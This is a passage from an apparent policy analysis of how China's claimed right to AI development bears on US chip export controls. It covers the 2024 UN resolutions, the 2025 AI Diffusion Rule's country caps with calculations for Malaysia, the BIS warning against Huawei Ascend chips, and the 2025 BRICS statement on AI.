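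The US had developing countries in mind too. Diplomats told Axios that Washington had accepted comments and changes from 120 countries. At the request of developing countries, the drafters recognised that AI threatens jobs and that fair access to it depends on electricity and broadband. Jake Sullivan, who had called in 2022 for as large a technological lead as possible, welcomed a text that "squarely addresses the priorities of many developing countries" (Sullivan 2024, *Statement from National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan*). The two positions are consistent if the US wants to lead in the most advanced systems and help other countries with ordinary uses of AI, but that may not reassure a government that hopes to build advanced systems of its own.

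*The UN General Assembly Adopts U.S.-Led Resolution* (2024), a note published by the American Society of International Law, goes through the March resolution clause by clause. The Assembly called for more capacity-building, funding and technology transfer for developing countries, and for domestic rules under which developers would find and reduce risks before releasing a system. The resolution created no binding rules and no process for writing any. The South Centre (2024), a think tank that developing countries set up in Geneva, stressed the parts on closing divides between rich and poor countries and on technical and financial assistance.

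The two resolutions share whole phrases. In both, the Assembly wrote of bridging "artificial intelligence and other digital divides between and within countries" and warned of the "improper or malicious design, development, deployment and use" of AI systems. Both also cover only non-military AI. The phrase "safe, secure and trustworthy", which runs through the Chinese text, came from the executive order on AI that President Biden signed in October 2023. China was therefore asking states in July to approve a lot of wording they had already approved in March.

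The American text is more specific about human rights. In March the Assembly called on states to stop using AI systems that cannot operate in line with human rights law or that pose "undue risks to the enjoyment of human rights", a passage that UN News (2024) highlighted. In July it said more generally that human rights must be respected. The difference matters to the chip dispute because BIS had cited human rights abuses as one reason for its controls. American diplomats can cite the March resolution, which China co-sponsored, against AI surveillance, but it does not authorise anyone to withhold chips.

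### How the Chinese text reached consensus

China put its draft forward on 25 June 2024 with 27 other states. The UN General Assembly's printed list of sponsors includes Algeria, Cuba, Iran, Nigeria, Pakistan and Venezuela, but not the United States. The group was about the same size as the one behind the 2021 resolution, but now included Indonesia, which was not on the 2021 list. It also included Kazakhstan, where companies had needed a US licence for advanced chips since October 2023. More than 110 other states added their names in the next six days.

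The draft of 25 June has the same wording as the resolution the Assembly adopted, so the bargaining took place before that date. China Daily mentions four rounds of consultations as well as bilateral talks, and quotes Fu as saying that China had "actively taken on board the reasonable views and suggestions" of other members. He did not say which suggestions China had accepted or which members had made them. The UN General Assembly's catalogue entry lists no earlier draft.

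Governments that object to part of a resolution but do not want to block it often explain their position in the meeting, and such a speech might have shown who asked for what. The UN's press summary of that day's debates, *Worried about Increasing Extreme Violence Worldwide*, includes only one speech on the AI text, China's introduction. The summary does include a Russian complaint made before the Assembly adopted a resolution on fair play in sport, so it would probably have mentioned a substantial American statement on AI, though it could have left out a short one.

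Any account of who changed the text is therefore an inference. The United States may have bargained China down from "equal rights" to "equal opportunities". American negotiators had a motive, and Fu thanked the United States for its "positive role" throughout the process. But Chinese diplomats had seen in 2021 how many states would refuse to support a text about restrictions, and they may have left the contentious phrases out of their first draft. The phrase "mutually agreed terms" is even weaker evidence of who was bargaining, since UN drafters have attached it to technology transfer for decades.

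Bloomberg called the resolution "largely symbolic" and said its importance lay in the contest between Washington and Beijing to write the rules for AI. The resolution suited both governments. China could show that it led on an issue developing countries cared about. By sponsoring the text, the United States avoided appearing to oppose help for poor countries, and it did not have to change any export rules.

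### Fu Cong's reading and the American one

Within hours of the resolution's adoption, Fu used it to argue against US investment restrictions. Ten days earlier, on 21 June, the US Treasury had proposed a rule that would ban some American investments in Chinese AI, chips and quantum computing and require investors to report others. Fu told reporters that China was "firmly opposed to these sanctions", although the rule was still a draft, and that the rule would "divide the world" on AI standards and rules.

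Fu said that the American measures did not foster an inclusive business environment, and he urged Washington to reverse them. Arab News and Lederer both reported his remarks alongside the resolution's sixth paragraph, in which the Assembly called for a "fair, open, inclusive and non-discriminatory business environment" for AI. Chinese state media also gave that paragraph prominence. Zhang (2024) put the call in the opening sentence of *UN adopts resolution on AI that China proposed*, next to capacity-building.

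Fu was objecting to a proposed Treasury rule on American investment in China. He was complaining mainly on China's behalf, since the proposal did not concern investment in countries such as Kenya or Bolivia. Neither Lederer nor Arab News reports that he mentioned export controls on chips or a right to development, but he could have made the same argument against the chip controls.

The paragraph supports China's argument more than it first appears to. The Assembly called for a non-discriminatory business environment "across the life cycle" of AI systems, and in the preamble it defined that life cycle to include "sale" and "procurement" as well as design and use. A rule that treats a buyer in Shanghai differently from one in London looks discriminatory. China can also point out that the Assembly addressed the paragraph to the whole international community, which includes the United States.

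However, the paragraph covers AI systems, whereas chips are components that those systems run on. It also covers only "safe, secure and trustworthy" systems, which the Assembly says must respect human rights, and only those outside the military domain. US officials could say that they restrict chips because they can't tell whether the buyer's system will meet those conditions. They could also repeat their answer to the charge of unequal rules, that the risk of military use differs by country, which the paragraph neither confirms nor refutes.

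The paragraph also poses a difficulty for China, because if a business environment has to be open and non-discriminatory, foreign AI companies can ask why China keeps out their services, including Hugging Face.

On 2 July, the day after the resolution was adopted without a vote, Nate Evans, a spokesperson for the US mission to the UN, said that negotiators had shaped the Chinese text to advance the "vision and approach" of the American resolution. The phrases shared by the two resolutions support his account, though they do not prove that American diplomats added them. They do show why Washington could regard the July text as a continuation of its own.

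Fu also called the resolutions complementary, with the American one "more general" and the Chinese one about capacity-building. The disagreement was over what the sixth paragraph implies for US policy. Evans's statement means that Fu could not claim consensus for his reading, though it does not make that reading wrong, since one sponsor cannot decide alone what a resolution means. The United States evidently did not think it was condemning its own investment rule, and nothing suggests that the other sponsors had considered the question.

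### The Secretary-General's reports and compute

Most of the resolution is encouragement. Its one firm request was that the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, report to the Assembly's eightieth session, which opened in September 2025. The report was to describe the "unique challenges faced by developing countries" in building AI capacity and recommend ways to meet them. It is unclear what became of it.

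UN Secretary-General Guterres did discuss compute at length in *Innovative voluntary financing options for artificial intelligence capacity-building* (2025). He wrote it in response to the Global Digital Compact, a broader agreement on technology that governments adopted in September 2024. It is easily mistaken for the report that China's resolution requested, particularly because the UN presented it to the public during the eightieth session, as IISD, a research institute that follows UN negotiations, noted.

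Guterres called it "critical" that countries establish a minimum of computing infrastructure, including data storage, that both public bodies and private companies can use. He argued that this would let them adapt existing AI models to local needs and would strengthen "national autonomy". A country needs fairly little compute to use or customise someone else's model, but a great deal to create an advanced one.

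He sorted countries into five tiers, numbered 0 to 4. Tier 0 countries have unreliable internet connections, unstable electricity, few trained people and little computing power. Tier 1 countries have basic computers in universities or government offices, and Tier 2 countries have national data centres or high-performance clusters. Tier 3 countries use AI widely and have access to advanced cloud services. Tier 4 countries develop the leading models and have large computing capacity at home. To reach Tier 4, a country needs "advanced hardware" and the ability to train large models.

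For the lowest two tiers, Guterres suggested "a minimal local compute capacity supplemented by cloud-based solutions", which means a few machines in the country and computing rented from elsewhere. Private investors expect too little return to pay for more, so the money would have to come from governments, philanthropists or aid. His list of needs also includes datasets in local languages, trained workers and national plans, but it does not include relief from export controls. In 2024, 84 per cent of the least developed countries had no national AI strategy.

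Although the UN report calls compute critical, its account gives China's argument only limited support. If Washington dropped every chip control, a country in the lowest tier would still lack the electricity and money to run a large data centre. The controls matter more to countries trying to move up a tier. A government that wants a national cluster may well want Nvidia's chips, and a slow or uncertain licence could delay the project even if approval eventually came. China fits the description of the top tier, where access to the best chips matters most. Its diplomats are right that compute is a development problem, but the shortage in the poorest countries is largely different from China's.

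Guterres raised a more ambitious possibility in *Science, technology and innovation for sustainable development* (2025), a report he submitted to the eightieth session under a different resolution. Drawing on work by the UN's trade and development agency, he wrote that countries could share AI infrastructure on the model of CERN, the physics laboratory near Geneva that its member states fund together. Researchers from poor countries could then use powerful machines without each country having to buy its own. Someone would still have to supply the chips, and the members would have to agree on who could use them and for what. Exporting governments now decide these matters through licensing, so a shared centre would move the dispute to its governing board.

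The UN later set up a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a regular forum for states and other groups. Its agenda included building "capacity in high-performance computing" in developing countries, according to the United Nations. This goes further than the 2024 resolution, which did not mention computing power, but it still concerns help with building capacity and does not require anyone to sell chips.

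In July 2026 Guterres said that a third of humanity was still offline and that computing power, expertise and investment were concentrated in a few countries and companies. Global Issues' *Guterres* (2026) reported that more than 20 countries, including China, had nominated centres for a UN-supported network on AI capacity-building. Guterres also said he would soon present recommendations for a Global Fund for AI, two years after the Assembly had asked for more public and private financing.

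## The 2025 US country caps and the warning against Huawei chips

When the UN adopted China's capacity-building resolution in July 2024, most developing countries could still buy as many advanced chips as they could pay for. On 13 January 2025, a week before President Biden left office, the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced a rule that would have ended this for nearly all of them. The Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, commonly called the AI Diffusion Rule, would have required companies to get a licence to send the best AI chips anywhere, with exemptions and limits that depended on the buyer's country.

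AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), a copy of the rule in a database of AI policy documents, lists the 18 allies that BIS exempted from the caps, including Britain, Canada, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and ten of the European Union's 27 members. Buyers there could have as many chips as they wanted if their parent companies were also from the United States or an exempt ally.

BIS kept its presumption that it would refuse export license applications for Macau and countries under a US arms embargo. This group included China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, but also some of the world's poorest countries. The law firm Perkins Coie's list of the group includes Afghanistan, the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Haiti, Somalia and South Sudan.

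That left about 150 countries, and BIS capped the computing power each could import. It would normally approve licences for a capped country until the chips' combined processing score for 2025 to 2027 reached 790 million, and would then refuse them. BIS had used this score since 2022, but would now add it up across all of a country's purchases.

A capped country could get more chips in several ways. Small orders, up to a score of 26.9 million per buyer per year, needed no licence and did not count towards the cap. A government could double its cap by signing an agreement with Washington on export controls, clean energy and technology security. A local company that met American security standards could become an approved data-centre operator and buy up to 320,000 advanced chips over two years, according to the White House (2025). American and allied companies could apply for a wider approval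 and place up to 7 per cent of their chips in any one capped country. Chips for approved operators did not count towards a country's cap either, according to BIS's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*.

A developing country could have hosted far more computing power than its cap, mostly in data centres that American companies owned or the US government had vetted. The limit was tightest on chips that the country's own government and companies could own without American approval of how they ran them.

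### Malaysia's cap in Nvidia chips

Malaysia was a capped country with large plans for data centres. The standard chip for training AI models at the time was Nvidia's H100, the successor to the A100. It performs about 1,979 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, so its processing score is

1,979 × 8 = 15,832.

Dividing Malaysia's cap by this score gives the number of H100s it could have imported over the three years:

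790,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 49,900.

CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework*, an analysis from a Washington think tank, puts the three-year country cap at 49,901 chips, and the White House rounded the figure to 50,000. The limit for small orders, calculated the same way, is 26,900,000 ÷ 15,832, or about 1,699 chips per buyer per year. Thirty unrelated universities and companies that each bought the maximum could have imported more in one year than the country cap allowed in three.

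CSIS puts the cost of 50,000 H100s at roughly $1.25 billion, far more than most developing countries could spend on chips. It also reports that OpenAI trained GPT-4, its leading model of 2023, on about 25,000 A100s. Those chips score 4,992 each, for a total of about 125 million, less than a sixth of the cap. If Malaysia had put all its H100s in one data centre and run them at 40 per cent of their 8-bit speed, it could have performed 10²⁶ operations in about a month, the threshold BIS used to identify the most advanced models.

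The cap was small, however, for Malaysia's data-centre industry. CSIS cites a projection that the country's data centres would grow from 100 megawatts in 2023 to about 3,500 in 2027, with nearly half designed for the newest AI chips. An H100 needs about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling. The 49,900 allowed under the cap would therefore use some 70 megawatts, around 4 per cent of the planned AI capacity, and approved operators would have had to fill the rest.

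The cap would also have become less generous with time, because the exempt countries could keep buying chips while a capped country's share of the world's computing power shrank. CSIS calculates that the same allowance would cover about 22,000 of Nvidia's B200 chips or 13,000 of its later GB300s. Either number would give the country the same computing power, because each GB300 does more work.

### Why BIS wanted the caps

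In *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework for the Responsible Diffusion* (2025), BIS said that advanced AI could help hostile governments and criminals make chemical or biological weapons, attack computer networks and carry out mass surveillance. It also wanted to stop chips from reaching China through other countries. CSIS attributes the caps mainly to this second aim. American officials could not inspect every data centre in 150 countries, so they would limit the number of chips sent to each country, which would leave fewer that could be diverted to China.

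BIS also controlled model weights for the first time. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who copies them has the model without having paid for the compute used to train it. BIS would require a licence to export the weights of a closed model (one whose developer keeps them private) if training had taken at least 10²⁶ operations. It would refuse licences by default for users based outside the United States and the exempt countries. The control left out models whose weights anyone can download and closed models weaker than the best of those.

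The control on weights helps explain why BIS cared where data centres were. If a company trains a model in Kuala Lumpur, the weights are there too, and a spy could steal them even if the owners were honest. The rule was closer to the safety case than earlier ones had been, because it covered powerful AI models as well as chips. But BIS described the danger as misuse by people, and did not argue that slowing rivals would give researchers time to make AI systems reliable.

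Some of the official reasons were about economic leadership. The White House said it was essential "that the world's AI runs on American rails" and that the United States should not "offshore this critical technology". FR Tracker's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) reproduces the rule's preamble, in which BIS cited a 2018 law. Under that law, national security "requires that the United States maintain its leadership" in science and technology. If leadership is part of security by definition, almost any sale that helps a competitor catch up becomes a security matter. That is close to what Chinese officials mean by overstretching national security, although BIS was applying a definition that Congress had written.

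### Guo Jiakun and the "right to technological progress"

China's foreign ministry replied the next day. Its spokesperson, Guo Jiakun, told reporters that AI should not become "a game for the rich countries and the wealthy", according to the ministry's English transcript, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Guo Jiakun's Regular Press Conference on January 14, 2025*. He said the United States was splitting the world into tiers to maintain its supremacy, and accused it of trying to deny China and other developing countries "the right to make their own progress in science and development".

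Mo (2025), in *China voices opposition to US new export rules*, translated the last phrase as "the right to technological progress and development". In either translation, the right is narrower than the one in the 1986 Declaration, which Guo did not cite. He cited the Global AI Governance Initiative and the 2024 capacity-building resolution. He also called for an "open, inclusive, and non-discriminatory environment" for AI, which is nearly the wording of the resolution's sixth paragraph.

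Guo also described the rule as "barring access" to countries not close to Washington. This was true of China and the other embargoed countries, but Malaysia and India could still have bought tens of thousands of chips. He grouped China, which BIS had been refusing chips since 2022, with countries about to face a quota for the first time when he spoke of "developing countries, including China".

China had a practical interest in those countries' quotas. A Chinese company that could not import Nvidia's best chips could rent them in Malaysia, so when Chinese diplomats defended Malaysia's access to chips, they were also defending access for ByteDance, the Chinese company that owns TikTok. According to CSIS, ByteDance was expected to lease 628 megawatts of data-centre capacity in Malaysia by 2027.

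### Why the charge of inequality fitted this rule

Chinese officials had been calling the controls unequal since 2023, and in January 2025 the US country caps gave them much better evidence. Every country exempt from the caps was rich, and none was in Africa, Latin America, South Asia or South-East Asia. BIS also left many rich countries off the exempt list, including Switzerland, Israel, Singapore and Poland, so it had not simply drawn a line between rich and poor.

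The caps were also harder than the earlier rules to defend as a judgement of risk, because BIS gave each of the 150 capped countries the same allowance. India, with more than 1.4 billion people, got as much as Malaysia, with about 35 million, and CSIS points out that India, Israel and Switzerland were in the same group as Yemen. Once a country had used up its allowance, BIS would refuse even a buyer whose peaceful purpose nobody doubted, unless that buyer became an approved operator. Such a limit is a reasonable way to reduce the total number of chips that might leak, but the burden falls on honest buyers who apply late.

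The most useful evidence for Guo's claim about purpose came from Jake Sullivan, then in his last week as national security adviser. He said in the BIS announcement that the rule "ensures frontier AI training infrastructure remains in the United States and closely allied countries" and would also spread American AI around the world. Together these statements describe a division of labour in which the United States and its allies build the most advanced models and other countries use them. American officials had deliberately limited what developing countries could become, though this falls short of depriving them of technological progress, since a country can make a great deal of progress by using AI well.

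CSIS thought being capped at all would cause more resentment than the number of chips allowed. Few of the capped countries had a realistic chance of building a leading model, but CSIS argued there is a difference between "you were never going to win anyway" and "you are not allowed to try".

The caps would have done little harm to the poorest countries. A country without reliable electricity would not have reached the cap of 49,900 H100s by 2027, and its universities could have ordered up to 1,699 a year without a licence. If any poor countries had a strong complaint, it was those under arms embargoes. BIS did not extend the exemption for small orders to the Democratic Republic of Congo, so a university in Kinshasa could not have used it, although one in Nairobi could. Guo did not mention this, perhaps because the 2023 controls already covered the embargoed countries and the new rule changed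 little for them.

### What defenders of the rule answered

The White House replied that most buyers would hardly notice the rule because "the overwhelming majority of chip orders", especially those from universities, hospitals and research organisations, were small enough to need no licence. It also called this an improvement on the existing system, which was true for some countries. CSIS notes that buyers in parts of the Middle East and Central Asia, who had needed a licence for any advanced chip since 2023, could now have placed small orders without one. The rule that Guo condemned would therefore have made it easier for a laboratory in Kazakhstan, for example, to buy a small number of advanced chips.

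But small orders could make up nearly all of the orders and only a modest share of the chips, because a single large data centre may use as many chips as hundreds of small buyers. The countries with the most to lose were those planning large data centres. CSIS expected India to suffer most after Malaysia, because India had about 3,000 megawatts of planned capacity and its richest man, Mukesh Ambani, had announced a single site of that size. CSIS also named Indonesia and Brazil.

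According to CSIS, the rule's defenders outside the government said that most of the world's AI data centres were already in the United States and the exempt countries. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, put the share at more than 75 per cent. This shows that the rule would have disrupted little existing business, but it does not address the complaint about future development, since a government that wants to catch up objects to a rule that locks in the present distribution. A better defence, which CSIS also mentions, is that AI may soon become so dangerous that offending 150 countries is justified. That defence depends on how soon AI becomes that dangerous and on whether the caps would have made anyone safer.

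The White House also described the caps as negotiable, because a government could double its cap by aligning its policies with Washington's. That offer makes the rule look more like coercion. China's case under Article 14 of the draft covenant, which covers economic coercion, had been weak because the United States asked for nothing in return for its chips. In the Diffusion Rule, it asked other governments to change their export controls. CSIS adds that companies seeking approval would have had to cut their supply-chain ties with China. Offering more chips in exchange for cooperation is an ordinary bargain between states, and probably lawful, but a Chinese lawyer would have had a stronger argument.

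### How capped countries reacted

The European Commission was among the first to object, saying on the day of the announcement that it was concerned about restrictions on some EU members. The caps applied to 17 member states. The EU, a group of mostly rich states, was complaining about unequal treatment and not invoking a right to development.

CSIS expected governments in the developing world to accept the rule in public and resent it in private. It thought the richer ones would try to win exempt status, and that some might work together on less advanced chips of their own to avoid depending on Washington or Beijing. These were an American analyst's predictions, and CSIS also wrongly predicted that the Trump administration would probably keep the rule and expand it.

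Governments that wanted many chips had good reason to negotiate with Washington instead of joining China's protest. The United Arab Emirates, a country of about ten million people, had already spent months on an arrangement between Microsoft and its own AI company, G42, and CSIS expected the Emirates to welcome the rule's clear path to approval. In May 2025, while President Trump was visiting the Gulf, Reuters reported a preliminary agreement under which the Emirates could import 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year. Each year's imports could be ten times what the cap allowed over three years.

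### The withdrawal of the rule

American companies also opposed the rule. Oracle, which had planned to invest $6.5 billion in Malaysia, published a series of attacks on the rule. Guo had cited the industry's opposition in his reply. On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, the Commerce Department announced that it was withdrawing the rule and would replace it.

The department said the rule would have burdened companies, stifled innovation and damaged relations with dozens of countries by downgrading them to "second-tier status". This resembled Guo's complaint about tiers, but the department was concerned with American diplomacy and sales. Nothing suggests that talk of a right to technological progress had persuaded it. The following week, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said the rule's basic assumptions had proved "fundamentally flawed", as Wang and Ma (2025)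 reported in *China vows to counter US curbs on AI chips*.

The caps therefore never stopped a shipment. Miller & Chevalier, a Washington law firm, noted in 2026 that BIS was not enforcing the rule but had still not formally repealed it. The older licence requirements stayed in force, including those for companies with headquarters in China, as BIS reminded exporters in May 2026.

### The guidance on Huawei's Ascend chips

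On the day it withdrew the caps, BIS issued guidance about Chinese AI chips. The most advanced were the Ascend processors that Huawei, China's largest telecoms equipment maker, had developed as an alternative to Nvidia's. BIS first announced that using Ascend chips "anywhere in the world violates U.S. export controls", but soon changed the announcement to say that it was alerting industry to the risks of using them (Li, 2025).

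BIS reasoned in *Guidance on Application of General Prohibition 10 (GP10)* (2025) that Huawei had probably designed the chips with American software, or had them made on equipment that depended on American technology. US export rules would then apply to the chips even if they had never left China. Huawei would have needed an American licence to send its designs to the factory, and the factory would have needed another to send back the finished chips. BIS thought Huawei and the factory had probably broken the rules by acting without these licences.

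General Prohibition 10 also applies to customers, since it forbids anyone to buy, sell, finance, transport or use an item knowing that a violation of the export rules has occurred or is about to occur in connection with it. BIS published its suspicions about three chips, the Ascend 910B, 910C and 910D, which made it hard for buyers to claim ignorance. It advised buyers to check with their suppliers that the licences existed, and warned of fines, imprisonment and loss of export privileges. A data-centre company in Malaysia that lost its export privileges could also lose access to Nvidia chips.

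The guidance was a much bolder use of American power than a refusal to sell. China did not have to explain why an importing country's sovereignty should outweigh an exporting country's, because the United States was threatening foreign customers who might want to buy chips that Huawei wanted to sell. Telling a company in another country which supplier to avoid is a fairly clear case of the interference that Article 8 of the draft covenant would forbid. US officials would answer that Huawei had made the chips with American technology it was not entitled to use, so buying them was like knowingly buying stolen goods. The strength of that answer depends on whether a state's conditions on its technology may still apply after others have used it abroad to make something new.

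### The commerce ministry's statement of 21 May

China's commerce ministry responded to the softened announcement on 19 May. It acknowledged that BIS had changed its wording but said the "discriminatory nature" of the guidance remained, according to the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN (2025). It also complained that the guidance went against what the two governments had just agreed at trade talks in Geneva.

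Two days later it issued a longer statement, which Xinhua reported in *China calls U.S. attempt to ban Chinese chips "unilateral bullying and protectionism"* (2025). A spokesperson said the American measures took away other countries' "right to develop advanced computing chips" and to build industries such as AI. The spokesperson also accused Washington of harming Chinese companies and undermining "China's development interests".

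In January, Guo had complained that developing countries could not buy enough American chips, and in May the ministry complained that they could not safely buy Chinese ones. The ministry was invoking other countries' right to development, but the goods were China's exports and Huawei bore the most direct loss. The claim could still be true, since the same restriction can hurt both a seller and its customers, but assessing it requires asking what the customers lost.

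The BIS guidance left other countries able to develop chips. It warned against using Chinese processors but would not stop India or Brazil from designing their own. A country that wanted a chip industry might even benefit from less competition from Huawei. The ministry's argument was stronger for AI, which a country can't develop without chips. But most countries could still buy from Nvidia, and BIS had withdrawn the caps the same day it issued the guidance. Those countries mainly lost a second supplier, and with it some bargaining power over price and conditions. The People's Daily (2025), the Communist Party's newspaper, described the loss better in June when it referred to other nations' right "to choose their own path in artificial intelligence".

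The claim is strongest for the countries that neither the ministry nor Guo mentioned. By default, BIS would refuse to allow exports of Nvidia's best chips to Haiti or the Democratic Republic of Congo, so the warning against Huawei chips threatened their only other likely source.

The ministry also warned that any organisation or individual that helped carry out the American measures could be breaking Chinese law. *China urges US to rectify restrictions on advanced Chinese chips* (Wang, 2025) quotes the ministry as naming the Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law, which China adopted in 2021 to punish compliance with foreign measures against it. Yang Jie, a Shanghai lawyer whom Wang and Ma interviewed, said that Beijing could also use its list of "unreliable" foreign companies and its export controls on rare earths, metals that electronics makers need.

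A Malaysian company that had ordered Ascend chips could then face American penalties for using them and Chinese penalties for heeding the American warning and cancelling the order. The Chinese threat would matter most to companies with assets or customers in China. But the threat is hard to reconcile with the ministry's demand, in the same statement, that the United States respect other countries' rights. If a country is free to choose its own path in AI, its companies should be free to decide that Huawei's chips are not worth the legal risk.

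### Malaysia's Huawei project

Malaysia had faced this problem two days before the ministry's statement. On 19 May 2025, deputy communications minister Teo Nie Ching announced that the country would be the first to run Huawei's Ascend servers on a national scale, with 3,000 units in place by 2026. David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI, publicly cited the project as a warning about Chinese competition. The next day, Teo's office withdrew her remarks about Huawei without giving a reason. Malaysia's trade ministry then said the project was private and that the government had neither developed nor endorsed it. Huawei said it had sold no Ascend chips in the country.

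American pressure may explain this. Fortune (2025) wrote that week that Washington was "keen to suppress" the use of Huawei's chips. Or a deputy minister may have lent the government's name to a private company's plan and then had to take it back. In either case, the Malaysian government did not defend the project as an exercise of its right to develop AI. It had many Nvidia chips at stake, and it chose to distance itself somewhat from Huawei just before China spoke up for countries in its position.

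### How many chips Huawei can supply

The value of a right to buy from Huawei also depends on how many chips Huawei can sell. Estimates for 2025 differ widely. CSIS, using SemiAnalysis's figures, expected China to have produced 1.8 million Ascend 910B and 910C chips by the end of the year. It expected American companies to have 14.3 million AI chips, most of them faster, in the United States alone. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year and that most or all would go to Chinese customers. Kessler had an interest in a low estimate because it supported his view that the controls were working, but CSIS, whose estimate was much higher, also expected China to serve its own market first.

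Bloomberg reported in September 2025 that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 of its 910C chips in 2026, roughly twice as many as in 2025. That target included chips for China. The 910C performs about 780 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, which gives it a processing score of 780 × 16 = 12,480, about four-fifths of an H100's. Huawei would need about 63,000 chips (790,000,000 ÷ 12,480) to supply one country with as much computing power as the Diffusion Rule would have allowed that country.

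At that rate, the 600,000 910C chips Huawei plans to make in 2026 would fill the caps of nine countries and leave none for China. If Huawei exported a tenth of them, those 60,000 chips would not quite fill Malaysia's cap.

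## The BRICS statement of 2025 and the New Delhi Declaration of 2026

China wrote the Global AI Governance Initiative alone and introduced the UN resolutions, so those texts are weak evidence of what other developing countries think about chip controls. Two later texts are better evidence because China endorsed them but could not dictate their wording. Brazil chaired the BRICS group of emerging economies when its leaders agreed on a statement on AI in July 2025, and India hosted the AI Impact Summit, which produced a declaration in February 2026.

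### The BRICS statement on AI

BRICS is named after Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa. Egypt, Ethiopia, Indonesia, Iran and the United Arab Emirates joined later. In *BRICS Summit signs historic commitment in Rio*, D'Auria counted the leaders of 11 economies at the 2025 summit, including Saudi Arabia, whose membership was unclear. Brazil, India, Indonesia and South Africa had not co-sponsored China's 2021 resolution on peaceful uses, so their agreement to a text on AI means more than that of Russia or Iran.

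The leaders connected AI with the right to development by name, which China had not done in the Initiative or the 2024 resolution. One guideline in the BRICS statement is headed "Digital Sovereignty and the Right to Development are Central to Global AI Governance". Under it, they supported the right of all countries to benefit from AI, regulate it at home, build research capacity and "foster technological autonomy".

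They did not cite the 1986 Declaration. Like China's white paper, they gave these rights to countries, whereas the Declaration refers to persons and peoples. Most of the list also concerns what a government may do inside its own borders. Refusing an export licence does not stop Brazil from regulating AI, though it could slow Brazilian research.

The leaders declared that all countries have "the right to benefit from, develop, and use AI", whatever their stage of economic development. This is close to the Initiative's "equal rights to develop and use AI", but it omits the word "equal" and the reference to a country's social system. The leaders also called for cooperation to "facilitate access to AI technology and critical components". Processors are critical to AI, so a Chinese diplomat could fairly read the phrase as including chips. The phrase is a stronger reference to hardware than anything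 in the 2024 resolution.

But the leaders did not identify anyone as blocking access. When they asked governments to "remove barriers" later in the same sentence, they meant barriers to finance. The statement does not mention chips, computing power, export controls or coercive measures.

On trade, the BRICS leaders similarly kept the Initiative's complaint about barriers but did not blame them on monopolies or coercive measures. They proposed to "avoid barriers to global AI development and supply chains" through inclusive cooperation. On technology transfer, they asked for less than the UN had in 2024. They listed "the international transfer of technology" among the interests that governments should weigh against intellectual property rights, but did not ask anyone to transfer more technology.

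Trivium China's *BRICS statement on global AI governance mirrors China's initiative* (2025), from a consultancy that follows Chinese policy, compares the statement with China's Initiative. The comparison is fair for the general aims, such as a larger role for the UN and a right of all countries to develop AI. It is less fair for the passages that matter to the chip dispute, where the BRICS statement is milder than the Initiative.

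The leaders wanted safety as well as access. They wanted humans to keep "ultimate authority and oversight", and governments to address "both immediate and long-term risks in accordance with national policies and security considerations". US officials could quote the end of that passage in defence of the controls, since it lets each government apply its own view of security. The guidelines "strictly refer" to non-military AI, so, like the 2024 resolution, they do not cover the military reasons BIS gave for the controls.

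The statement has a paragraph on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do. The leaders asked for a "prudent approach" and warned that AGI "concentrated in the hands of a few actors" could worsen inequality and create new kinds of dependence. They did not discuss people losing control of such a system. Their position conflicts with the safety case for chip controls, because they saw the danger in the same long lead that is supposed to give a few developers time to be careful.

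### Coercive measures in the Rio declaration

The leaders condemned economic coercion in a different text from the same summit, BRICS's *Rio de Janeiro Declaration* (2025), which covers subjects from farming to outer space. The declaration says that "unilateral coercive measures that are contrary to international law" harm human rights in the targeted countries, "including the rights to development, health and food security", and deepen the digital divide.

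That sentence contains most of China's argument, which is that pressure from one state on another damages a right to development and widens a technological gap as a result. But the leaders' examples were economic sanctions and secondary sanctions, which penalise third parties for dealing with a sanctioned country. Russia and Iran, both under heavy Western sanctions, had obvious reasons to want the paragraph.

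An ordinary refusal to export chips does not fit these examples well. The American guidance on Huawei's Ascend chips fits better, because it threatened customers in other countries. In either case, China would still have to show that the measure breaks international law, the same difficulty it faced with the 2024 resolution.

The declaration's paragraph on trade also omits part of China's argument. The BRICS leaders objected to tariffs, to "non-tariff measures" and to protectionism "under the guise of environmental objectives". An export licence is a non-tariff measure, so the complaint could cover one that breaks World Trade Organization (WTO) rules. But the leaders did not mention China's standing charge that the United States uses national security as a pretext.

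The leaders had the phrase "coercive measures" available but did not use it in the AI statement. Some members may have objected to it, or different officials may have drafted the two texts. It is plausible that India and the United Arab Emirates objected, because they wanted American chips, but neither text shows that they did.

### What Brazil and India wanted

President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva of Brazil complained more about rich people and their companies than about Washington. He told the summit that AI must not become "a tool of manipulation in the hands of millionaires", according to D'Auria in *Artificial intelligence must not be a privilege for the few*. The statement reflects this concern, as the leaders wanted to protect copyright "against unauthorized AI use" and ensure fair payment for creators. Such rules would cost Chinese as well as American developers money.

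Brazil's public news agency led its report, *BRICS calls for open source for technology in a statement on AI* (Cardoso, 2025), with the leaders' support for open-source AI and knowledge sharing. Open-source models reduce a country's dependence on the companies that make closed ones, but the country still needs chips to run them. The leaders suggested closing infrastructure gaps through domestic measures and multilateral development banks, which lend to poorer countries.

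Brazil had a stake in the chip rules because it was planning large data centres. But the United States had withdrawn the country caps before the summit, so Brazil's main obstacles were cost and capacity. If Brazil is serious about "technological autonomy", it would also need to be cautious about depending on Huawei.

Indian Prime Minister Narendra Modi came closer to addressing export controls. He told the BRICS leaders that no country should use critical minerals or technology "for its own selfish gain or as a weapon against others" (Embassy of India in Cairo, *English Translation of Prime Minister's Statement during the BRICS Session*, 2025). China could apply the point about technology to the United States. But Modi mentioned critical minerals first, and China dominates the refining of many of them. He was defending India's supplies against anyone who might cut them off, including China.

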